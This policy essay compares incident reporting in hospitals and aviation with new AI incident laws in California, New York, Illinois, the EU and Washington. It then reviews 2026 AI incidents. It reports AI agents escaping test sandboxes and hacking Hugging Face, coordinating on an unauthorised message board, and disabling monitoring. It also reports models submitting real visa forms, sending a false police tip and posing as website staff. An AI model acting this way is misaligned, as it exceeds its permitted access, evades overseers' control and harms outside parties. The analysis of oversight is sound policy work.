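Carl Macrae, a psychologist who has studied how airlines handle incidents, argues in *The problem with incident reporting* (2015) that hospitals copied aviation's reporting forms without copying what happens after someone fills one in. He contrasts two images that British patient-safety reformers borrowed from aviation. In the first, someone finds a faulty orange wire in one aircraft, and airlines around the world quickly check theirs. The second is the 47 four-drawer filing cabinets in which British Airways kept its old investigations in 1989, far too many for anyone to search for patterns. Reformers wanted health care to act on reports as airlines did in the first image, but Macrae thinks it built an archive like the second.

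Macrae treats an incident report as only a prompt to find out more. It comes from one person with a partial view and is often wrong, and a longer form will not fix that. A report that a patient received someone else's medicine is enough to start an investigation, which can then supply the details. He thinks hospitals should ask mainly for reports of serious, unusual or surprising events and count common ones another way. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in England's national database, and one more report of a fall is unlikely to teach anyone much. He says airline investigators worry that important reports can get lost when they receive too many.

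Macrae also thinks hospitals should do more than send feedback, because staff who only get a message back may come to treat reporting as a way to hand problems to someone else. He would involve them in investigating and fixing the problems. The obstetric division in Ontario, where a committee sometimes invited the person who had filed a report, came close to this. Macrae wants an independent safety team to receive the reports, so that a line manager can't filter out bad news or use it to discipline people. He wants managers to account for the improvements they have made rather than for the number of incidents on their wards.

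In 2014, researchers put similar questions to eleven leading patient-safety experts, three of whom had contributed to the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human*. The experts largely agreed that health care had encouraged reporting without preparing to deal with the results. One admitted that those who recommended it had not thought much about who would analyse the reports or how to cope with the volume. Others complained that money and trained analysts were scarce and that doctors had never really taken part.

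Many of these experts also believed that visible inaction had led staff, especially doctors, to stop reporting the incidents that mattered. This was professional judgement rather than measurement, and some of the experts were explaining the disappointing results of systems they had helped to build. Their opinion matches what English hospital staff said in interviews about poor feedback. One expert also complained that American law protects reports so thoroughly that hospitals strip out nearly everything useful before sharing them, which resembles the problem with confidential data at Washington.

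The collision supports Macrae's main point, because the FAA had plenty of reports and did far too little with them. It fits less well with his picture of aviation as the industry that gets this right. Airlines, the FAA and the controllers' union all had committees to review reports, and none identified the risk of a collision between a plane and a helicopter.

It also exposes a weakness in asking only for surprising events. By 2024 a helicopter passing close to an airliner over the Potomac was not surprising. No single encounter would have stood out, and the danger was clearest in how often they happened. Counting them reliably required radar data rather than pilots' reports, for all the reasons Macrae gives. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them, and tell the operators involved soon after each one. Macrae similarly proposed counting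 routine falls by other means and keeping reports for what can't be explained from instrument data.

The controllers had already worked out where the danger was and what to do about it, so a database alone would not have got the helicopter route moved. There is no record that any manager ever had to explain why the route stayed where it was.

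## What AI incident laws require once a report arrives

Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents, or soon will. Their rules give some detail on who must report and how quickly, but much less on what anyone must do with the report.

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a model that can carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. The agent switches off some of the software that records its actions, although nobody told it to. An engineer notices within the hour and stops the test before any harm results. This resembles the case of the nurse and the look-alike syringes. As of December 2026, no law clearly requires the company to report the incident to any government.

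### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists four kinds:

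- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

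A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The agent that switched off its logging could qualify only as the fourth kind of incident. The company would have to conclude that the agent had been deceptive and that its behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company that would prefer not to report could easily conclude otherwise. The other three kinds require actual harm, so the law yields hardly any reports of near misses. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories by requiring actual harm in response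 to the bill's opponents.

A company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its models poorly can report months after the event and still be on time. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one such delay, in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026 and the company detected it only in late September.

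According to the text of the law on CounselStack, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to give the cause or anything the company has done to prevent a repeat. Macrae thinks a hospital report need only prompt people to find out more, so he might accept a report this short, but his argument depends on someone following it up.

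OES "shall review" developers' reports and "may review" reports from the public. The law sets no deadline for a review and doesn't define what one involves. OES has no duty to investigate, ask for a fix or reply, so it could comply with the law by reading a company's report and filing it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, points out that OES also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. The attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless the company has broken a law.

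Either office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, so it might still reach someone who can act, but neither office has to pass it on.

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also send OES summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. OES must keep these summaries secure, but the section that governs its work doesn't require it to review them.

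The law requires feedback for one group, the staff at large developers who work on these risks. The company must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Every month, it must tell anyone who has raised one how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. According to LawAI, the company's board must also hear about the concerns and responses every quarter. This feedback is close to what hospital staff say they want. But the state doesn't have to give such updates to a company or member of the public that sends it a report.

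The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will learn very little from them. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. In May 2026, the agency's page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, had a link for submitting reports but no count of those received.

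The first summary could be nearly empty. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the law's definition. A count of zero would be even harder to interpret than a falling count of hospital incidents, because it could mean that the models were safe, that the threshold was too high or that companies had not reported incidents. If there are incidents, OES may struggle to describe them usefully without identifying the company, since so few companies train models this large.

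California may also stop receiving some reports. OES can designate a federal rule or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that opts in then satisfies California's law by following the federal document, even if that document doesn't require reports to California.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, so neither had required any company to report by December 2026. Fischer and Presta say both give companies 72 hours to report and use essentially California's definition of a critical safety incident. The two states will therefore learn of disasters sooner, but they are no more likely than California to learn of the agent that switched off its logging.

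New York had opened registration for large developers by November 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced that a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and issue annual reports. The unit could ask a company what it did after an incident, but an annual report about the industry does not replace a reply to the company that reported the incident.

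Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). An auditor could discover that a company never reported an incident, or that it reported one and then changed nothing. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that how well the audits work will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors, and whether anyone checks their work. California's legislators had planned independent audits from 2030 but dropped them from SB 53 before passing it.

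### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or is part of a medical device.

Article 55 of the act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". California does not require developers to report corrective measures. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The agent caused none of these, so its developer would probably not have to report the incident.

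It is harder to tell whether companies must report cyberattacks by AI agents. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that its guidance isn't binding. They think it's unclear whether OpenAI had to report its models' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule.

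The Commission has much stronger powers than OES once it receives a report. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, evaluate the model, ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. But it doesn't have to use these powers, so a developer could send in an honest report and hear nothing, as in California.

The rules for high-risk systems come closest to requiring follow-up. Under Article 73, the company that provides the system has 15 days to tell the national authority about a serious incident, or 10 if somebody has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The company must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report, but it has plenty of discretion over which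 measures are appropriate.

These duties are not yet in effect. A July 2026 amendment postponed the act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Once the duties apply, they will cover a faulty hiring tool more clearly than an experimental agent inside an AI company.

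### Guidance and demands from Washington

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that other laws cover some incidents. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors. Every state also requires companies to notify people about certain leaks of personal data. Neither rule would cover the agent, because it didn't leak any data or cost investors money.

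In October 2026, the federal government's standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published guidance that would cover it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers "near-misses", in which an agent only comes close to doing so. The definition of a control incident excludes cases in which an outsider uses hidden instructions to trick an agent into misbehaving, because those actions were instructed.

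The guidance lists ten practices that cover much of what the state laws leave out. Under the guidance, a company should preserve and analyse the evidence, strengthen its containment before restarting the agent, work with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for root-cause analysis and after-action reports, and sets up channels for sending information about incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

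All of this is voluntary, and the ten practices apply to the organisations that train and test the agents. The practices don't commit the agencies to do anything with the information they receive. Some of that work may come later, since NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists information sharing and a clearer division of responsibilities between companies among the areas for future work.

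The White House has been less patient. On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government and other systems, the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, issued a statement to all AI companies. The task force said they must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", remedy all harm, and put in place safeguards to prevent a repeat, and it called this "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the statement in full.

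On paper, this is the broadest American demand for corrective action. But as Curi and colleagues note, the statement did not explain how the government would enforce it or penalise a company that ignored it. It also did not define "incident", so a cautious company might report the agent that switched off its logging, while another could reasonably decide that the task force meant only cases like Anthropic's, which affected outsiders.

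The White House's AI task force may settle what the government must do once it receives a report. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for its work. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for AI companies to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents. If he designs only how companies submit reports, the government will have a reporting channel but no duty to respond.

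The task force may also have softened its approach to penalties. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the website of the software company Emergent, says that officials at a mid-November meeting advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months so that companies would report serious incidents voluntarily. The post relies on an unnamed official, so it is weak evidence.

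### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed at least two different reporting systems. H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would direct NIST to create a voluntary system with CISA's help. According to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 9333*, the system would cover vulnerabilities, accidents, misuse and any other behaviour that can break a safety policy or have undesirable effects, even if nobody meant harm. That definition includes the agent, but because reporting would be voluntary, a company could choose not to report it.

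The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill by the Texas congressman Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to report incidents involving models that the Commerce Department designates. Companies would have seven days to report, and the department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). KTBB's *Rep. Moran introduces AI bill* lists attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown among the events that companies might have to report, so the agent's behavior could well count. A company could file an incomplete first report and add to it later, so it could report before it understood the cause.

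The duty to tell Congress would ensure that the worst reports reached people with the power to respond, but it would not require anyone to fix the model or explain why they hadn't.

A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require annual independent audits and publication of the results with sensitive details removed, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). None of these bills is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

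### Penalties for silence and consequences for the hazard

A company can face a penalty for hiding an incident, for causing it, or for leaving the hazard in place afterwards. The American state laws deal mainly with hiding incidents. In California, a company that fails to report a critical safety incident can be fined up to $1 million, a maximum that legislators had cut from $10 million. New York's law also allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers.

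If California has a 5% chance of finding out about a hidden incident, silence costs the company at most $50,000 on average, the same amount as in the chemical spill example. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour. Employees could make detection more likely, since the law protects those who tell the authorities that their employer failed to report. But LawAI notes that contractors get no protection, and that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, though the employee can also sue.

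Moran's bill would make failing to report an incident much more expensive. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* describes penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a separate offence. Hiding an incident for 30 days could cost about $60 million, or $3 million on average if the chance of detection is the same 5%.

Reporting carries risks for a company even where the reporting law imposes no fine for the incident. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what the company knew and when, which is evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. California exempts reports from public records law, which keeps them from journalists, but OES can still pass them to agencies that might punish the company. Moran's bill would shield reports from public disclosure while letting the Commerce Department use them to enforce the rules.

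The consequences of leaving the hazard in place are much less certain. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to follow it. If an incident shows that a developer ignored its framework, the state can fine it for that. A developer whose framework made few commitments would have few that it could be fined for breaking. SB 53 also has no separate penalty for failing to fix the problem, even if a developer followed its framework, reported six similar incidents and fixed none of them.

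The EU can go further, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks as well as report incidents. It can fine a developer that breaches either duty up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American think tank's comparison of the three state laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. That pace of change is a good reason for legislators not to dictate how a company repairs its model, but a much weaker reason not to require OES to reply to a report or to ask the company six months later what it changed.

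The table shows what each set of rules, excluding the bills, requires after a report. The three states require the receiving body to do little with an individual report beyond receiving it and, in California, reviewing it.

| Rules | Investigation | Corrective action | Feedback to the reporter | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | State must review developers' reports, but need not investigate | Only what the developer's own framework promises | Monthly for staff who report inside a large developer; none from the state | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
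| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | No specific duty for each report | No direct duty | No specific duty | Annual reports from a state office |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Annual independent audits from 2028, not tied to a report | No direct duty | No specific duty | No specific duty for each report |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Commission may investigate | Developer must report possible measures; Commission may demand them | No specific duty | No specific duty for each report |
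| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Company must investigate | Company must act; authority must take appropriate measures within seven days | Only through any measures the authority takes | No specific duty for each report |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Recommended for companies | Recommended for companies | No duty on the agencies | Recommended for companies |
| White House task force statement | Not specified | Demanded of companies, with no stated penalty | No duty on the government | Demanded of companies, with no stated penalty |

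## What followed the AI incidents disclosed so far

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and they had got out of a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

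The breach has an unusually detailed public record, so it is a good case for tracing what happened to the early warnings and what followed the disclosure.

### A near miss in May

The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins two months before the breach. In late May, a company team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised to communicate with each other without permission. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to. As far as anyone knew, no outsider had been harmed, so this was the kind of near miss that reporting systems exist to collect.

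On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. But the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were talking to each other. By July 8 the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again, and by July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

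More than six weeks passed between the sighting in May and the breach. As with the helicopter route near Washington, the people who had seen the danger were not the ones with the power to remove it. If the team reported what it saw in May and nobody passed the report on, it has a reason to keep quiet next time. If it didn't recognise the sighting as a warning worth reporting, it needs something closer to the Ontario obstetricians' list of events that staff must always report. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

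### Who found the breach, and who said so

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement, on July 21, that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, and it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems. The August timeline shows that Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI, which had caused it. Hugging Face went public on July 16. OpenAI's alert came on July 19 and concerned suspicious activity on its own network, which investigators connected to Hugging Face on July 20.

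OpenAI then took only about a day to tell Hugging Face and the public, but silence would have been risky. Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack and had gone to law enforcement, so the chance of detection (*q* in Kaplow and Shavell's model) was high. Silence would be much less risky for a developer whose agents had broken into a company that never noticed.

OpenAI's follow-up was thorough in several ways. The company stopped research use of the unreleased model that had driven the attack, tightened its controls even though this somewhat slowed its research, and told a software supplier about the flaw that OpenAI's models had exploited. It also began notifying other services where the models had got into accounts. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

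Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives outside the two companies were demanding details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI published a full technical report on August 26. On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

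This is more explanation than a nurse who reports a hazard usually gets. But the company produced most of it about itself, under pressure from a victim and the press, and no regulator that had received an incident report had asked for it.

### Below the threshold, then in court

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that the state had said the breach didn't meet the threshold in SB 53, its reporting law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

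In an August post, OpenAI also called for a stronger law, asking California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. It may have learned from the breach, but one expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that tougher rules could also protect the company's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the safeguards.

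The state concluded that the breach was too minor for SB 53, its AI incident law, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI over it. He announced an investigation in September, served the company with a subpoena on September 30, and filed the lawsuit on November 16. He relied on two much older kinds of law, one against unfair and deceptive business practices and the other against public nuisances, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

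Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises the main allegations, which are that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, of which it had publicly disclosed only 27.

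If those numbers are right, the public had heard of at most a third of the incidents. The completeness figures for hospitals are similar, but most of the missing hospital incidents never reached the hospital's records, while OpenAI knew about all 80 of its own. The figure doesn't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. OpenAI had said in late July that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face breach, and many of them could be minor. Outsiders can't check this while the company decides which incidents to describe.

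Bonta also complains that his subpoenas produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Even so, an official with legal powers seems to have learned of more than 50 incidents that the public didn't know about.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand what its models had done, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and would keep working with the attorney general's office. Boone (2026) reports both sides in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

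Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each undisclosed incident as one violation by each entity, the total would be about $270,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order it to change its practices. Such an order would be corrective action, which California's reporting law does not clearly empower anyone to demand.

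### Does the lawsuit punish the incident or the silence?

The lawsuit could make companies more or less willing to disclose incidents, depending on which part of it they pay attention to.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of keeping incidents from the public. If he wins on that point, companies will face a higher penalty for concealment (*s* in Kaplow and Shavell's model) and will have a stronger reason to publish the incidents they discover.

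But the attorney general also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it. In early October, according to Boone, the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This closely resembles the hypothetical agent that switched off its logging, which no law clearly required its developer to report. OpenAI reported the problem publicly anyway, and about six weeks later the attorney general cited it in a lawsuit. He also cited OpenAI's published research on how more capable models become harder to supervise.

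A company lawyer who reads the complaint might well advise saying less next time. Arlen describes this danger, which arises when firms that come forward are also penalized. The lawyer would have to weigh it against the accusation of secrecy, but OpenAI would have been open to the nuisance claim even if it had published all 80 incidents. OpenAI published its accounts without the clear promise that people who report to NASA get about how the regulator may use what they write.

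### Anthropic's transcripts and visa forms

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Another company had misconfigured the test environment, so the models could reach the internet. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

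Anthropic found its three cases by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, according to SecurityWeek. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted the search, though Anthropic may have had other reasons. The scan missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR to investigate. The batch contained a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system. Anthropic might never have found it if it hadn't had to prepare its records for an outsider.

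Anthropic temporarily paused some training and some of its tests of hacking ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI had also paused some work. Both companies took this corrective action voluntarily, and it presumably slowed them down in a very competitive industry.

In October Anthropic reported that a model had filed 20 incomplete US visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on October 8. An official said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had compromised its systems.

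The same disclosure covered the false tip about a murder sent to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic told the police in early October, and that they criticised the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it.

On the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's AI task force demanded that the company be fully open with the public and the organisations affected, and that it provide "remediation services" to those organisations and to any Americans who had been harmed. The task force described Anthropic's use of government systems as "unauthorized and fraudulent". Curi and colleagues point out that the administration's approach to AI companies had until then been voluntary, at least in name.

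The political reaction was large for an incident involving 20 forms that nobody processed. The task force announced no penalty for Anthropic, but the government publicly accused the company of fraud even though it had come forward voluntarily. A rival with a similar undisclosed incident could see that as a reason to keep quiet. However, the task force also warned that it wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification", and a company caught hiding an incident can expect much worse treatment. The two messages are compatible if the government is consistently gentler with companies that report early, but one case isn't enough to show whether it will be.

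EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since changed how it evaluates its models. If the change keeps tests off live websites, it will help the State Department more than an apology would.

### Two small organisations publish a near miss

In November, two organisations published a near miss that they had no legal duty to report, even though the theory predicts that people stop reporting near misses first. Neely (2026) summarises their accounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*.

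In October, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, although the answers didn't exist. They tried to break into the site and posed as Epoch staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one. This happened twice. Nobody was harmed in the incident.

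Trajectory published an account of its own mistakes, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, a detail that a company's lawyers might prefer to leave out. Epoch published its own account the same day and proposed minimum standards for companies that run such tests.

Neely thinks each organisation was honest because it knew the other would publish. He compares them to nineteenth-century insurers, who paid for ship inspections long before governments required them. He concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

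The explanation is plausible, and it also applies to Hugging Face. In both cases an outsider had its own evidence and a reason to talk. When an incident stays inside one company, nobody else can publish it. A small supplier may also be less willing to disclose an incident involving a large developer whose business it depends on, for the same reason that auditors in Gujarat were reluctant to upset the plants that paid them.

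### Why companies had shared so little before

A month before the Hugging Face breach, McGregor (2026), the founder of the best-known public collection of AI incidents, wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies and governments had mostly failed to contribute. He began work in late 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database. He wanted the AI industry to have a shared record of its failures, as aviation does, so that companies would stop repeating each other's mistakes. The database was supposed to be one of many, with firms and governments collecting and sharing incidents, but almost eight years later this had not happened as he had hoped.

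McGregor says that thousands of researchers, teachers and engineers have used the database, and that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, based its common framework for reporting AI incidents partly on the database's work. But outsiders usually know much less about an incident's cause than the company does. A newspaper can report that a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice, but it usually can't say which change in training led to that advice.

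McGregor mainly blames liability. To win a lawsuit against a company, a plaintiff has to show that it caused harm, and an incident report is a written record of harm. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome. Hoefer also worries that candid reports expose companies to liability.

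Companies still collect information about their failures, he says, but tend to file it as user complaints, bug reports or model flaws. Hospital staff who "fix and forget" a wrong dose may not think of it as an incident, whereas a company might know that a failure is an incident and avoid the word on legal advice.

He has a related explanation for governments. They have long collected information about security vulnerabilities, which companies and the public both see as useful, but collecting evidence of harm is politically harder because it can increase the liability of powerful companies. He notes that the US agency responsible for consumer products had to fight for its power to publish data on hazards.

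McGregor has spent years asking companies for this information, so his opinion deserves some weight, but he doesn't test it against other explanations. Companies may also have kept incidents private because they had little to gain from sharing them. The firm that writes up a failure does the work and takes the embarrassment, while its competitors get much of the benefit. This is the same free-rider problem as with potholes, and it would remain even if nobody could sue.

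Later events only partly fit McGregor's account. OpenAI was already facing a growing number of product liability lawsuits when it published its accounts of the breach, so fear of liability didn't keep it silent once Hugging Face had gone public. But most of the incidents that companies disclosed after July involved agents getting into computer systems, and McGregor expected security incidents to be easier to share than other harms. Companies also published these accounts on their own websites and chose what to include, which falls far short of the shared record he wanted.

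McGregor says aviation reporting works because people know the system exists to prevent repeat incidents. The history of NASA's system suggests that immunity matters at least as much, which strengthens his point about liability.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can publish an incident only if its staff are willing to report it. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, writes that they were involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

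The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. OpenAI said the researchers had committed a "breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that a thorough investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI added that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust.

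Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the breach. He said he replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and that he got no further details. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts.

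Outsiders can't judge whether the punishment fitted the offence, because OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information involved, though it may have good reasons for that. A company that holds dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information, and an employee can break them while sincerely trying to make the company safer. But a company could also find it convenient to describe unwelcome candour as a breach of those rules.

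The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had chilled open disagreement about safety. Colleagues who believe the company fired the three for telling an outside investigator too much will be more careful with the next investigator, even if that belief is false. Morrison and Milliken describe how such beliefs spread through conversation in a workplace. OpenAI could partly prevent this by telling staff exactly what they may share with evaluators and whom to ask when unsure.

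There is no public count of internal safety reports at OpenAI from before and after the dismissals, so the researchers' fear remains a reasonable but unconfirmed prediction. Even if the total held steady, employees could have stopped filing the reports most likely to get someone into trouble.

### Are companies disclosing more?

The number of public accounts clearly rose after July. By October, Curi and colleagues noted that posts by the big AI companies about their models' misbehaviour had been increasing for several weeks. These disclosures received responses, so the increase does not contradict the expectation that reporting should decline when reports go unanswered. Five months is also too short to tell whether the increase will last.

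More disclosures could simply mean more incidents, since the models were becoming more capable. The dates suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When the developer found or identified it | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude model breaks into an outside system | January | August | August or later |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 9 |
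| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From about July 10 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic model sends a false police tip | July | Late September | October 9 |

Two of these incidents began before the Hugging Face breach, but Anthropic found them only afterwards. Companies were therefore finding and publishing older incidents as well as having new ones, so reporting probably became more complete.

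In these four cases, companies generally took much longer to find the incident than to announce it. OpenAI needed about ten days to trace the breach to its models, and Anthropic needed around seven months to find the incident from January. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened either search. But the table includes only incidents that companies chose to disclose. If Bonta is right, OpenAI knew of more than 50 others that it has not disclosed.

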